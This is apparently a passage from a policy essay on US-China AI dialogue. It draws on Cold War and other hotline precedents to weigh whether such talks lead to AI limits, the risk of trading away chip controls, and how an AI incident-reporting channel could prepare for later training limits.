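The order of events does not prove that one caused the other. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis can explain both agreements of 1963, and Gorbachev's new policies can explain both of 1987. In other cases, no limits followed. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971 and notify each other of missile tests, yet both have built nuclear arsenals without any agreed ceiling. The United States and China have consulted on safety at sea since 1998 but have never agreed to limit a weapon.

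These cases are evidence against the claim that talks alone lead to limits. They do not show that talks prevent limits, which would require a case where governments were ready to accept a limit and then used a hotline as an excuse to refuse it. Neither Washington nor Beijing had offered to cap its own AI before they agreed on the dialogue. Even Trump's "joint guardrails" went further than his position in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

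A more practical danger is that one side might make concessions just to secure talks. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva meeting for the State Department, suspects that China is more interested in the most advanced AI than its officials claim, and he wants Washington to negotiate with its own interests in mind. China would like relief from chip controls, and an American president eager for a successful summit might offer it in return for little more than another meeting. That had not happened by November 2026, when Washington tightened the controls three days before the leaders met.

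The risk reduction centres suggest that a channel for warnings could also support later agreements. When the INF Treaty took effect in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to send inspection notices, and the centres already had the staff and equipment. A US-China channel for AI incidents could similarly help a later agreement if it led both governments to require reports from their developers and train officials to assess them. A limit on AI training would need the same reports and officials, and it would take longer to introduce if the governments began preparing only after signing it.
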